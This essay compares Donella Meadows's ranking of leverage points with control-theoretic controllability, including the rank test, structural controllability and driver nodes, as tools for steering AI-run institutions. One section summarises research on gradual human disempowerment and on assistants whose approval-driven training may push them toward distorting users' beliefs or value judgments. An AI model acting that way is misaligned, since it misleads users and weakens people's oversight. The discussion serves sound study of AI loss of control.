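# Leverage points and formal controllability as guides to steering social systems run by AI

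## What do leverage points and controllability each claim about a system?

In *Leverage Points*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows describes leverage points as places in a system, such as a corporation, economy, city or ecosystem, where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". She ranks twelve kinds of leverage point by how much they can achieve. Controllability is a concept from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with making machines behave as intended. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. For simple enough models, a matrix calculation called the rank test determines whether a system is controllable.

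Leverage points and controllability both address the problem of how to improve a city, a market or a public service when people can act directly on only a few parts of it.

### A bath with two taps

A bath is a simple system for introducing the vocabulary. Water runs in from a hot tap and a cold tap and leaks out past a badly fitting plug, while a bather adjusts the taps to stay comfortable.

The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The streams from the taps and the leak past the plug are flows, the rates at which a stock fills or drains. The heat in the tub is a second stock, which the hot tap fills and the leak drains. Stocks change only through their flows, so they take time to respond. A bather who opens the hot tap all the way still sits in lukewarm water for a few minutes.

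A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes. A bather who finds the water too cool opens the hot tap, then turns it down as the water warms. This is a negative loop, which corrects a deviation. Now suppose a plumber has swapped the handles. The bather finds the water too hot and turns down what she thinks is the hot tap. This reduces the cold water instead, so the water gets hotter and she turns the same handle further. This is a positive loop, which amplifies a deviation, whether the effect is good or bad.

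Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy (2023), in *What is System Dynamics Modeling?*, point out that every loop must contain at least one stock, because otherwise a variable would need several values at once. They also trace delays to accumulation. The pipe between the boiler and the tub holds water that has left the boiler but not yet reached the tub. A bather who forgets about the pipe opens the tap too far, scalds herself half a minute later and then overcorrects. Her loop is still negative, but if the pipe is long and she adjusts the tap impatiently, the temperature can keep swinging instead of settling at a comfortable level.

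Three more terms come from the mathematical side. The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what it does next. For the bath, these are the amounts of water and heat, plus the temperature of the water in the pipe if the pipe is long. How the bath got into that state doesn't affect what it does next. An input is a quantity that someone outside the modelled system can set over time, here how far each tap is open. A parameter is a number in the equations that normally stays fixed, such as the looseness of the plug or the temperature of the boiler.

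### The same bath in equations

Write w for the litres of water in the tub and h for the heat in it, counted from the temperature of the cold supply, so that cold water brings no heat at all. Let u₁ and u₂ be the flows from the hot and the cold tap in litres per minute. Suppose that the leak removes a fixed fraction k of the water each minute, which is a simplification of how real plugs leak, and that each litre of hot water carries c units of heat. Then, with a prime for the rate of change,

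w' = −k w + u₁ + u₂

h' = −k h + c u₁

The escaping water takes its heat with it, which is why the same k appears twice. Control theorists stack the state into one vector x = (w, h) and the inputs into another, u = (u₁, u₂), and write the whole thing as

x' = Ax + Bu

Here A has the rows (−k, 0) and (0, −k), and B has the rows (1, 1) and (c, 0). *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) describes A as the weighted wiring diagram of the system. Each entry gives the strength with which one state variable acts on another, and a zero means no direct influence. B specifies which variables each of the outside controller's inputs affects, and how strongly. Both taps add water, so the first row of B has two ones. Only the hot tap adds heat, so the second row has a zero for the cold tap.

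The bather herself is missing from these equations. She stands outside, and the taps are hers to set as she likes. But suppose she follows a fixed habit and opens the hot tap in proportion to the gap between the heat she wants, h*, and the heat she has, so that u₁ = g(h* − h). The second equation becomes

h' = −(k + cg) h + cg h*

and the hot tap has stopped being an input. Her habit has moved into A, her impatience g has become a parameter, and what remains to set from outside, as far as heat goes, is her target. Practitioners of system dynamics, the method of modelling social systems as stocks, flows, loops and delays and then simulating them, mostly draw the boundary in this second way, with the decision rule inside. Control theorists mostly leave the inputs free and ask what someone could do with them. The choice of boundary will matter a good deal once the one working the taps is an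 AI system.

### Two questions

Leverage points are the places in a system where a small change alters its behaviour most. A system is controllable with a given set of inputs if those inputs can take it to any state.

For the bath, the answer to the first question depends on which behaviour matters to the person asking. For the depth of the water, the best place to intervene is the plug. If the taps together deliver 10 litres a minute and the plug loses 10% of the water each minute, the level settles at 100 litres, where inflow and leak match. Pressing the plug in until it loses 8% raises that level to 125 litres, a sizeable effect for a small push. Correcting the swapped handles does far more, since it turns a runaway bath into one that corrects itself. For swings in temperature, the best place is probably the bather's impatience or the length of the pipe.

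The second question has a yes-or-no answer. With both taps, the answer is yes if the mathematics allows a tap to run backwards, because the bather can then choose heat and volume separately. Without the hot tap, the answer is no, even with a tighter plug, because cold water never adds heat.

A claim about leverage compares possible changes, which may include changes to parameters, to the wiring, or to who may set the inputs. A claim about controllability takes A and B as given and concerns only what the inputs can do within them. It is exact, unlike a claim about leverage, but only about the model. Liu and Barabási write that predicting from such equations requires an accurate wiring diagram, a description of how the parts interact, and precise values for the parameters. They concede that at least one of these is missing for most complex systems. Nobody can supply all three for a city, though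 a plumber could for a bath.

### One origin in feedback engineering

Both traditions grew out of engineering. Engineers used feedback long before they had a general theory of it. For example, the governor on James Watt's steam engine used a negative feedback loop, in which balls swung outward as the engine sped up and reduced the flow of steam.

In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Jay Forrester recalls coming to feedback as an electrical engineer. During the Second World War he worked under Gordon Brown at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on servomechanisms, the feedback devices that aim radar antennas and guns. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school, where he met people from General Electric who were puzzled that their household appliance plants would run three or four shifts and then, a few years later, lay off half their staff. Forrester found out how the company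 made its hiring and inventory decisions, then worked out by hand how those decisions would affect inventories, employees and orders from week to week. He found that employment could swing even when orders stayed constant, and so without a business cycle, because managers were reacting to the delayed effects of their own decisions.

In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, took the office next to Forrester's, and Forrester applied the method to cities. In his book *Urban Dynamics*, he concluded that building low-cost housing made poor districts poorer, because the housing attracted people who needed jobs while taking up land that employers could have used. City officials were furious, at least at first. Models of the whole world came next, along with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), whose lead author was Meadows.

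Forrester applied feedback to systems too untidy for proofs and relied on simulation, whereas Rudolf Kalman wanted proofs. Kalman also studied electrical engineering at MIT, where he took degrees in 1953 and 1954, according to the University of St Andrews' *Rudolf Emil Kalman*. He published the papers that made his name between 1960 and 1963. Once a system is written as x' = Ax + Bu, the matrices A and B fully determine how its inputs move it, so a question about a machine becomes a question in linear algebra. Some of the notions involved, including controllability, had appeared elsewhere, but in SIAM News' *Rudolph E. Kalman* (1994), two of his former students credit him with seeing how central they were.

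### Social systems run by AI

An AI-run social system is an institution, market or platform in which AI systems make most of the routine decisions. One example is a social media feed, where a recommender model picks what each user sees next and staff review very few of its picks. A benefits office is another, if a model checks each claim and decides which to pay and which to send for investigation. Such checks can go badly wrong. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite the Netherlands, where AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. In both examples the AI system takes the place of the bather with a fixed habit, and the people responsible for the result set a target or a threshold instead of making each decision.

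*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for worrying about steering such systems even if each of them does its job. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They do so because people act on them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or buying, and because they depend on people to function. A state that needs educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend rights, whatever its rulers would prefer. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms mostly serve people who can pay because they work.

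On this argument, both supports weaken together if AI systems replace that labour and thinking. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little need to keep its citizens content. Where incentives already reward harmful outcomes, AI systems will follow them more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, as when firms use economic power to shape policy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss is effectively irreversible, even though no AI system plotted to seize power. In terms of the bath example, voting and buying are inputs, while the dependence on human labour is a set of negative loops that run through people. Kulveit and colleagues expect the inputs to weaken and the loops to disappear.

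This argument is about mechanisms, and in January 2025 its authors could point to only a small share of economic choices that algorithms already made, in product recommendation, trading and logistics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two of those authors, has data, though about individuals and not institutions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that the exchange could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of even the most common type, distorted beliefs, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. More troublingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Developers train assistants partly on human approval, so feedback that ought to correct the assistant may push it the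 wrong way, as with the bather and the swapped handles. Sharma and colleagues allow for another reading, that many people simply like to defer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this type for commonly assuming that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this assumption because their scenario requires machines to outcompete people in almost every social function, but progress has not stopped since they wrote. Another qualification seems more important to me for anyone who wants to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

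### Steering is less than reaching every state

Controllability is the wrong standard for judging whether people keep the means to steer a system, or at least it is too strict in one respect and too lax in another. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. They define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Steering in this sense means getting outcomes that people want, and people seldom want to be able to reach every state, as controllability requires.

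If the bather has only a single tap, which delivers water at 39 degrees, the bath is not controllable. Starting from an empty tub, heat and volume rise in fixed proportion, so she can never have 100 litres at 30 degrees. This doesn't matter if she likes her baths at 39 degrees. A family that cannot agree on a temperature may have a fully controllable bath and still have no control over it as Chin and colleagues define control. Their definition requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate goals that fit the main one. Controllability concerns which states interventions can reach, not what the family should want or whether the thermometer works.

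Likewise, claimants at the benefits office need prompt payment and few false accusations, and the public needs to be able to change its mind about what the office is for. No minister needs to be able to produce every combination of backlog, error rate and spending.

Some social theorists would consider even this modest ambition unrealistic. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never control them. They recommend observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. Their reply is good because without some such notion we couldn't tell a well-steered institution from a badly steered one. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a legislature that sets the rules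 and incentives of a benefits office and reliably gets the results it wanted controls the outcome, even though it decides no claims itself.

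## How does Meadows rank the places to intervene, and on what grounds?

Meadows wrote the first version of her list during a meeting about the new world trade regime, which included the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization. She thought people were inventing a huge system with no idea how it would behave, and the safeguards they proposed were small parameter adjustments and weak negative feedback loops. Exasperated, she went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene, in increasing order of effectiveness. She later admitted that the list was not tightly reasoned, though she thought it distilled decades of analysis by many people.

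### From nine places to twelve

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997) reprints the first published version of the list, from the magazine *Whole Earth*. It has nine places to intervene, plus a tenth that Meadows numbered 0. After systems analysts and activists sent her comments, she published a list of twelve in 1999. She split buffers from the item on physical stocks and delays from the item on numbers, and renumbered item 0 as item 1.

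| Rank in 1999 | Place to intervene | Rank in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | 9 |
| 11 | Sizes of buffers, relative to their flows | part of 8 |
| 10 | Physical structure of stocks and flows | 8 |
| 9 | Lengths of delays, relative to the rate of change | part of 9 |
| 8 | Strength of negative loops | 7 |
| 7 | Gain around positive loops | 6 |
| 6 | Information flows | 5 |
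| 5 | Rules | 4 |
| 4 | Power to change the system's own structure | 3 |
| 3 | Goals | 2 |
| 2 | Paradigm | 1 |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | 0 |

The 1999 essay also describes Meadows's flip-chart list differently. In that account, physical flows rank above both kinds of feedback loop, and the distribution of power over the rules ranks third. If that account is accurate, she later moved physical structure from the middle of the list to near the bottom. Her stated reason for ranking it low is not that its effects are weak.

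Meadows's posthumous 2008 book, *Thinking in Systems*, keeps the twelve leverage points in the same order. It tones down some claims and leaves out her passages on chaos.

### Numbers and plumbing

Meadows ranks parameters, such as tax rates, subsidies and air quality standards, twelfth and last because changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. She guesses that 99% of people's attention goes to them. For example, Congress and the president argue about taxes and spending while the US national debt keeps growing, only at different rates. Replacing one politician with another belongs here too, because the newcomer adjusts the same parameters in response to the same information and rules.

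Meadows uses "behaviour" to mean a pattern over time, such as growth, stagnation or oscillation, more than the level where things settle. Pressing in the bath plug raises the water, but the tub still fills and then levels off, so its behaviour in her sense has changed little. Her own example is Los Angeles, where decades of strict standards have made the air less dirty without making it clean. A resident with asthma might call that a large effect, and Meadows grants that parameters matter a great deal to individuals, especially in the short term.

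Buffers come eleventh. A buffer is a stock that steadies a system because it is large relative to its flows. A shop that sells ten units a day can survive ten days without a delivery if it holds 100 units, but only two if it holds 20. Lakes have fewer catastrophic floods than rivers for the same reason. An oversized buffer makes a system sluggish and costs money to maintain, which is why businesses invented just-in-time inventories. Meadows thinks changing a buffer can have great, even magical, leverage, but she ranks buffers low because most are physical, like the reservoir behind a dam, and hard to change.

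She puts physical structure tenth for much the same reason. Hungary's road system sends all traffic from one side of the country to the other through central Budapest, and speed limits and traffic lights can't easily fix the resulting pollution and delays. Rebuilding is usually the slowest and most expensive kind of change, and sometimes it is impossible. For example, nobody can stop a baby boom from passing through the schools, then the job market, then retirement. The leverage comes from designing the structure well in the first place.

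Meadows ranks delays ninth. She once used a shower in an old London hotel where the water temperature took at least a minute to respond to the taps, so she kept swinging between hot and cold. A delay's effect depends on its length relative to how fast the stock is changing. Suppose a power plant takes five years to build. If demand grows by 2% a year, it will be about 10% higher when the plant opens, and a planner who ignored the growth will be slightly short of capacity. At 10% growth a year, demand will be 61% higher.

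Meadows would rank delays high if they were easier to change, but people can't do much about how long children and forests take to mature. It is usually easier to slow the growth that makes a delay dangerous, so she ranks growth rates higher. Shortening a delay, where possible, may also do harm. She expected faster transfers of information and money to make financial markets swing wildly.

### Loops and information

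From eighth place upward, the list moves from physical things to information and control, where Meadows believes there is more leverage, though she asserts this more than she argues for it. Eighth is the strength of negative loops relative to the disturbances they have to correct. A thermostat that copes with a cold day will fail if someone opens all the windows. She counts democracy as a negative loop because voters who learn what their representatives have done can keep or remove them. The loop weakens when money distorts what voters learn. She also warns against scrapping loops that rarely operate, such as the emergency cooling in a nuclear plant. Removing one saves money and has no visible effect until it's needed.

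The gain around positive loops, meaning how strongly each trip around the loop amplifies a change, ranks seventh. An unchecked positive loop will eventually destroy the system it drives. Reducing its gain gives the negative loops time to work, just as a driver going too fast does better to slow down than to ask for better brakes. In her social example, rich people collect interest, pay accountants to reduce their taxes and buy their children good educations, all of which makes them richer. She considers anti-poverty programmes a weak negative loop against this strong positive one, and would rather weaken the positive loop with inheritance taxes, progressive income taxes and good public schools.

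Information flows, in sixth place, concern who knows what. Meadows tells a story about a subdivision of identical houses, where households with the electricity meter in the front hall, where they could see it, used 30% less electricity than those with it in the basement. She ranks information above feedback loops because it can create a new loop where none existed, and usually costs much less than rebuilding anything physical. Her better-documented case is the Toxic Release Inventory, a 1986 requirement that US factories publicly report their hazardous emissions. It set no limits or fines, but reported emissions fell 40% by 1990. The information also has to come in a form that leads people to act well. Telling everyone who pumps from an aquifer that the water level is falling may start a race to pump the rest, so she would prefer a price that rises steeply once pumping outpaces recharge.

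### Rules, goals and paradigms

Rules come fifth because they define what everyone in a system is free to do. To show how powerful rules are, Meadows asked her students to imagine a college where students graded the teachers, or where nobody received a degree and people left once they had learned what they came for. Whoever writes the rules has even more power, which is why lobbyists gather where Congress drafts laws. She objected to the trade regime mainly because, in her view, corporations had designed its rules for their own benefit and shut out feedback from everyone else.

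Meadows ranks self-organization, a system's power to change its own structure, fourth. Examples are biological evolution, technical advance and social revolution. It ranks above rules because a system that has it can add or remove anything lower on the list, including rules, and so can survive almost any shock. Self-organization needs a varied stock of raw material, such as genes or ideas, and a way of testing new combinations, so Meadows counts the loss of species and cultures as a loss of this power. She notes that protecting variety is unpopular with people in charge because it means giving up some control.

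Meadows ranks the goals of the whole system third because everything lower on her list is shaped to serve them. If a corporation's real goal is to bring more and more of its surroundings under its control, its information, rules and inventiveness will all serve that goal. This is why she makes an exception to her view that new leaders change little. A leader at the very top can occasionally replace the system's goal, as she thinks Ronald Reagan did by insisting that the point was to get government off people's backs.

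Meadows ranks paradigms second. A paradigm is the set of shared assumptions from which goals and rules arise, such as the belief that growth is good or that a person can own land. She illustrates this with another of Forrester's sayings, that however a country writes its tax law, people will cheat, seek exemptions and lobby until actual payments match the shared idea of a fair distribution of the tax burden.

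Meadows ranks the power to transcend paradigms highest. This means recognising that no paradigm is simply true, which leaves a person free to choose whichever one suits the purpose. Her examples are people who throw off addictions, bring down empires or get burned at the stake. It is hard to see how anyone would apply this to a market or a ministry.

### Size of effect and ease of change

A leverage point gives a big result for a small shift, so a ranking of leverage points has to consider both how much a change achieves and how hard it is to make. Meadows considers both for the physical places. She says buffers, physical structure and delays can all have large effects, but she ranks them low because people can seldom change them. By effect alone, delays would rank much higher, as she says, and Budapest's roads probably would too.

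Meadows treats difficulty differently when it comes to paradigms. She anticipates the objection that they are harder to change than anything else and so belong at the bottom of the list. She replies that changing a paradigm is not physical, expensive or even slow, since it can happen in one person in a millisecond. She then concedes that whole societies resist it more than any other change. Her reply works for one person, but an economy changes only when a great many people come to share the new view. Drawing on Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about revolutions in science, she advises people to keep pointing out the old paradigm's failures, speak confidently from the new one and put its supporters in positions of visibility and power, which seems likely to take decades.

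Perhaps Meadows counts only material obstacles, such as time, money and concrete, and ignores opposition. This would make the ranking more consistent. It fits her treatment of information, which she recommends as cheap while noting that powerful people dislike sharing it. It also fits her view that growth is easier to slow than delays are to shorten, even though she thinks the world's leaders are fixated on growth. But a reformer with a small staff and a few years has to overcome opposition too, and may well find it easier to enlarge a reservoir than to change a nation's idea of fair taxation.

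The top of the list rests on a further argument, that higher items shape lower ones. Self-organization can alter loops and rules, goals direct self-organization, and paradigms give rise to goals. Even if this is right, an hour spent on paradigms may not achieve more than an hour spent on rules, because a paradigm can shape everything beneath it and still hardly change when someone tries to change it.

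The categories also overlap. Taxes are one of Meadows' standard examples of a parameter, but she also lists pollution taxes as a way to strengthen negative loops and progressive income tax as a way to weaken a positive one. A thermostat setting is both a number and a goal. Her most important caveat, which covers these cases, is that a parameter becomes a leverage point when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. For example, interest rates and birth rates can matter a great deal because they govern the gain around positive loops.

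The caveat is sensible, but it makes the bottom of the ranking hard to refute. A new subsidy that changes nothing fits the ranking, and one that transforms a city can be explained as having set off a higher item. Meadows needs the caveat herself, because early in the essay she presents subsidised low-income housing as a classic leverage point, although subsidies belong in twelfth place. Anyone who wants to use the list before acting must first study the particular system to learn which numbers drive which loops.

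Meadows calls the order "slithery" and says that every item has exceptions and that the list is not a recipe. She says the systems analysts she knows have no quick formula for finding leverage points, and need months or years to find them in an unfamiliar system. In Nonprofit Quarterly's version, she describes running up and down the list, trying out leverage points wherever she can find them. The list doesn't need a correct order when it is used this way, to prompt people to consider places they might overlook.

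### Pushing the wrong way

Even with a perfect ranking, people could still push a leverage point in the wrong direction. Meadows repeats a favourite story of Forrester's about this. Time after time, he would find a leverage point in a company, perhaps in its inventory or personnel policy, and then discover that everyone there was already pushing hard on it in the wrong direction.

Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, explains how intelligent people do this. Managers in troubled companies usually understood their immediate surroundings and could give good reasons for what they did, but they misjudged the combined effect of their policies. As at General Electric, those policies were often sufficient to cause the trouble, though the managers usually blamed outside forces. As the trouble grew, they did more of what was causing it.

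Forrester found the same spiral in cities. His argument against low-cost housing assumes that people move to any area more attractive than its neighbours until crowding, unemployment or some other drawback cancels the advantage. As the area gets poorer, residents and officials call for more cheap housing. He also tested job creation, training for the lowest-income group and federal aid to the city, and found that they ranged from ineffective to harmful.

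These results come from a model and depend heavily on its assumption about migration. If poor families move less readily than Forrester supposed, the benefits of housing last longer. The story about companies has a different weakness, since it includes no count, only the phrase "time after time". Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it makes high leverage dangerous as well as useful, because a mistake does more damage at a powerful place than at a weak one. Meadows believes that governments have correctly identified economic growth as a leverage point but are making such a mistake by speeding it up when they should slow it down.

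Forrester's story does not fit well with Meadows's claim that nearly all attention goes to the weakest places. His managers focused on the right place, but inventory and personnel policies look like matters of numbers and buffers, which she ranks at the bottom. Either such parameters are powerful more often than she suggests, or these companies were unusually sensitive to them.

### Redesign instead of control

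In *Dancing With Systems*, Meadows (2004) warns against expecting too much of better models as a cure for misjudged policies. Newcomers to systems analysis tend to think that they have found the key to prediction and control, as she did when she was a student at MIT. She came to believe that a system is inherently unpredictable and uncontrollable if it has feedback, can reorganise itself and is nonlinear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes. People can make such a system do exactly what they want only temporarily, if at all, and except for trivial aims, they don't know what to optimise.

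Here she means control in the everyday sense of making a real system do what one wants, which is different from the mathematical property that Kalman's test detects in a model. People can't control systems, she writes, but they can design and redesign them, and she offers fourteen practices for doing so. Some are moral, such as caring about more people and keeping standards high, and others are more like working habits. Meadows advises watching a system before changing it, with real data if possible, because people have assured her that milk prices were rising when they were falling. She also advises looking for what already works. A friend of hers in Guatemala saw aid agencies overlook a thriving local market when they came to create jobs. He concluded that small loans and classes in literacy and accounting would help the community more than a factory.

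Another practice is to make policies that respond to the state of the system. President Jimmy Carter proposed a tax on gasoline proportional to the share of US oil consumption that came from imports:

tax = k × (imported oil ÷ total oil consumption)

If k were one dollar a gallon, the tax would be 40 cents a gallon when imports supplied 40% of the oil and 10 cents when they supplied 10%. The tax, which Congress never passed, would have risen until it discouraged imports and fallen to zero if imports did, so nobody would have needed to forecast them.

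In control engineering terms, Carter's proposed tax is proportional feedback, like the bather opening the hot tap in proportion to the missing heat. So Meadows accepts some kinds of control. She recommends correcting a system continually as it moves, but rejects forecasting its future and forcing it along a planned path. Carter's tax also shows that whether a policy responds to what is happening matters more than whether it is a tax. A fixed gasoline tax is a parameter, while his version would have added a negative feedback loop.

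Her example of a bad redesign comes from Dartmouth College, where she taught. To save energy, the college removed the thermostats from individual offices and let a central computer control the temperature. When her office overheated, she had to phone someone across campus, who took hours or days to respond and often overcorrected. The temperature swung more than before, as expected when a feedback loop has a longer delay. She suggests that the college could have let professors keep their thermostats and charged them for the energy they used.

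In the same piece Meadows guesses that faulty or missing information causes 99% of what goes wrong in systems. *Thinking in Systems* reduces this to "most". Either way, it's odd that she ranks information only sixth. Both claims can be true if the most common fault is not the most powerful place to intervene, but someone deciding where to look first would do better to follow her guess than her ranking.

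### Four depths instead of twelve places

Later researchers have mostly used a shorter version. Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, sort the twelve places into four groups: parameters (places 12 to 10), feedbacks (9 to 7), design (6 to 4) and intent (3 to 1). They call the first two shallow and the last two deep. The review *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* defines design as the social structures and institutions that manage feedbacks and parameters, and intent as the values, goals and world views that give a system its direction. In conservation, according to *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability*, the share of land under protection is a parameter, a right for biodiversity to persist belongs to design, and respecting nature instead of exploiting it belongs to intent.

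The shorter version, with its four broad groups, is easier to use because a city council can decide whether a proposal changes a number or an institution without first settling whether information outranks rules. It also depends less on the exact order, which Meadows herself distrusted. Abson and colleagues argue explicitly that intent shapes design, design determines the feedbacks, and all three limit which parameters people can adjust. On this basis they criticise sustainability policy for concentrating on easy but weak interventions.

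Later literature departs from Meadows. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* summarizes its view as being that shallow places are easy to change but achieve little, while deep places are hard to change but may achieve a great deal. This view better reflects the difficulty of changing paradigms than Meadows' remark that one person's paradigm can change in a millisecond. But it is wrong about buffers, physical structure and delays, which have large effects and which she ranked low because they are hard to change. The four-part scheme puts Budapest's road network in the same group as a parking fee, so a planner who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the roads are easy to change and have little effect.

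The grouping also puts positive and negative loops into one category, feedbacks. This obscures some of her most useful advice, her argument for slowing a runaway loop before strengthening the loops that oppose it.

Real cases don't always fit one depth. *Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes* proposes four leverage points that cut across the groups. Small-scale farming, for instance, involves shallow matters such as crop rotation and fertiliser, but the system's design and intent limit how far it can spread. Abson and colleagues also allow that a shallow change, in parameters or feedbacks, could shift people's mindsets and eventually a system's intent. Their example is a better understanding of the effects of climate change. They describe such interactions as a crucial gap in knowledge. Södertörn University's summary of their article describes the article's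 themes more as claims for further research than as verified facts.

None of this supplies the quick formula for finding leverage points that Meadows lacked. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation*, a 2025 study, reports that researchers still have no standard, widely accepted method for identifying leverage points qualitatively. Its team looked for them on causal loop diagrams, which connect variables with signed arrows but don't include equations for the strength of each link.

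## What does the rank test for controllability decide?

Kalman's rank test requires the system's equations, which a causal loop diagram leaves out. Two people who apply the test to the same matrices A and B will get the same answer. Meadows never claimed this for her list of leverage points.

### How an input spreads through a system

Suppose the system x' = Ax + Bu starts with every state variable at zero. Ax is then zero too, so at first the state can move only in the directions given by the columns of B. A displacement Bu then produces further change at the rate ABu, so the inputs also push the state in the directions of the columns of AB, then of A²B, and so on.

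Take a benefits office where x₁ is the number of caseworkers above the usual level and x₂ is the backlog of claims, also measured from its usual level. A manager sets the rate of hiring u, and each extra caseworker clears m claims a week:

x₁' = u

x₂' = −m x₁

Here B is (1, 0), because hiring acts directly on staff and not on the backlog. AB is (0, −m), because staff act on the backlog. The two columns point in different directions, so the manager can reach any combination of staff and backlog with one input. To get a smaller backlog with the usual staff, she hires people, waits, and then lets them go.

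Liu and Barabási derive the general rule from the exact solution of the equations. For a system that starts at rest, this is

x(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−τ)) B u(τ) dτ

The exponential describes how the system carries a push at time τ forward to time t. Writing it as a power series gives

x(t) = B c₀ + AB c₁ + A²B c₂ + …

The coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on depend on the size and timing of the inputs. c₀ is the total input, while c₁ gives more weight to early inputs, which have had longer to spread through the system. A controller can adjust these coefficients separately by varying the input over time.

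The series looks endless, but for a system with n state variables only the first n terms matter. By a standard result of linear algebra, the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ and all higher powers are combinations of the lower ones, so they add no new directions. The states within reach are therefore the combinations of the columns of

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The rank of this matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. If the rank is n, the columns span the whole state space and the system is controllable. If the rank is lower, the system stays within a smaller region whatever the inputs are. The starting point doesn't affect this result, because the controller can account for how the system would drift without inputs.

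Most social systems are nonlinear, so the test applies to a linear approximation, usually around an equilibrium. A pass then means that the inputs can steer the system when it is near that equilibrium.

### Two offices on one budget

Now suppose that two benefits offices draw on one budget. Let x₁ and x₂ be the extra capacity in each, and let u be extra spending, which reaches both equally. Capacity fades as temporary staff leave, at rate a in the first office and b in the second:

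x₁' = −a x₁ + u

x₂' = −b x₂ + u

B is (1, 1) and AB is (−a, −b), so the matrix [B, AB] has the rows (1, −a) and (1, −b). A square matrix has full rank exactly when its determinant is not zero, and here the determinant is

1 × (−b) − (−a) × 1 = a − b

If both offices respond at the same rate, the determinant is zero and the rank is 1. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what has gone wrong:

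(x₁ − x₂)' = −a (x₁ − x₂)

The budget no longer appears, so any gap between the offices closes by itself, and no pattern of spending can widen it, reverse it or close it faster. The bath with a single tap at 39 degrees fails the rank test for the same reason, since heat and water leave through the plug at the same rate.

If the rates differ, the rank is 2 and one budget can steer both offices. Suppose the first office loses half of any extra capacity in a year and the second loses a quarter. A burst of spending adds 40 units to each. A year later, the first office has 20 left and the second has 30. A cut of 20 units to each then returns the first office to normal and leaves the second with 10 extra. The budget has helped only the second office, but it took a burst of 40 units and a cut of 20 to produce a gain of 10. The closer the two rates are, the larger the burst and cut must be for the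 same gain.

### Judging from the wiring

Nobody knows a and b exactly for a real agency, and larger models have hundreds of such numbers. Even with perfect data, the rank becomes hard to calculate accurately. With 100 state variables, the last block of the matrix contains A⁹⁹, and 0.5⁹⁹ is about 10⁻³⁰. Liu and Barabási warn that rounding errors make the calculated rank unreliable for large networks.

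In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin avoided both problems by treating each entry of A and B as either a fixed zero, where no link exists, or a free number of unknown size. A system is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free numbers passes the rank test. If one choice passes, almost every other choice does too.

In the two-office example, the determinant a − b is zero only when a = b, and two rates picked at random would almost never be equal. In general, a system fails the test only if certain polynomials in the link strengths equal zero. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a thin set of values, and a tiny change in the strength of one link can make it nonzero. So knowing which links exist is enough to determine whether the system is controllable for almost all strengths.

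Lin proved that only two faults in the pattern of connections can make a system structurally uncontrollable. One is an inaccessible node, a variable that no chain of arrows from any input reaches, such as an office that the budget doesn't affect even indirectly. The other is a dilation, a group of variables with fewer sources than members. The sources are all the variables and inputs with an arrow into the group, including any that belong to the group themselves.

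A head office that feeds two branches forms a dilation if nothing else influences the branches and nothing in them fades. Suppose the head office has state x₁ and acts on the branches with strengths p and q, so that x₂' = p x₁ and x₃' = q x₁. Then q x₂ − p x₃ never changes, whatever anyone does to the head office. This holds for all values of p and q, because the branches share a single source and so always change in fixed proportion. The two offices on one budget don't form a dilation, because their capacity fades. Each office's present capacity therefore influences its own future capacity, so each office counts as a source for itself.

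### Finding driver nodes by matching

Lin's theorem lets us check a given set of inputs, but not find how few would be enough or where to put them. Trying every set of variables in a network of N nodes means testing 2ᴺ − 1 sets, more than a billion for N = 30. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) showed how to avoid this search. Finding the smallest set of driver nodes, the variables that must each receive their own input, is equivalent to maximum matching, a problem that computers solve quickly.

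A matching is a set of arrows in which no two share a starting point and no two share an end point. A variable is matched if one of the chosen arrows points to it. In the largest possible matching, the unmatched variables are the driver nodes, so their number is

N_D = max(N − size of the largest matching, 1)

The rule is based on the idea that a variable can pass independent control to only one other variable. The chosen arrows form chains and closed loops. Each chain needs an input at its first variable, while a loop needs only a connection from a part of the network that already has an input.

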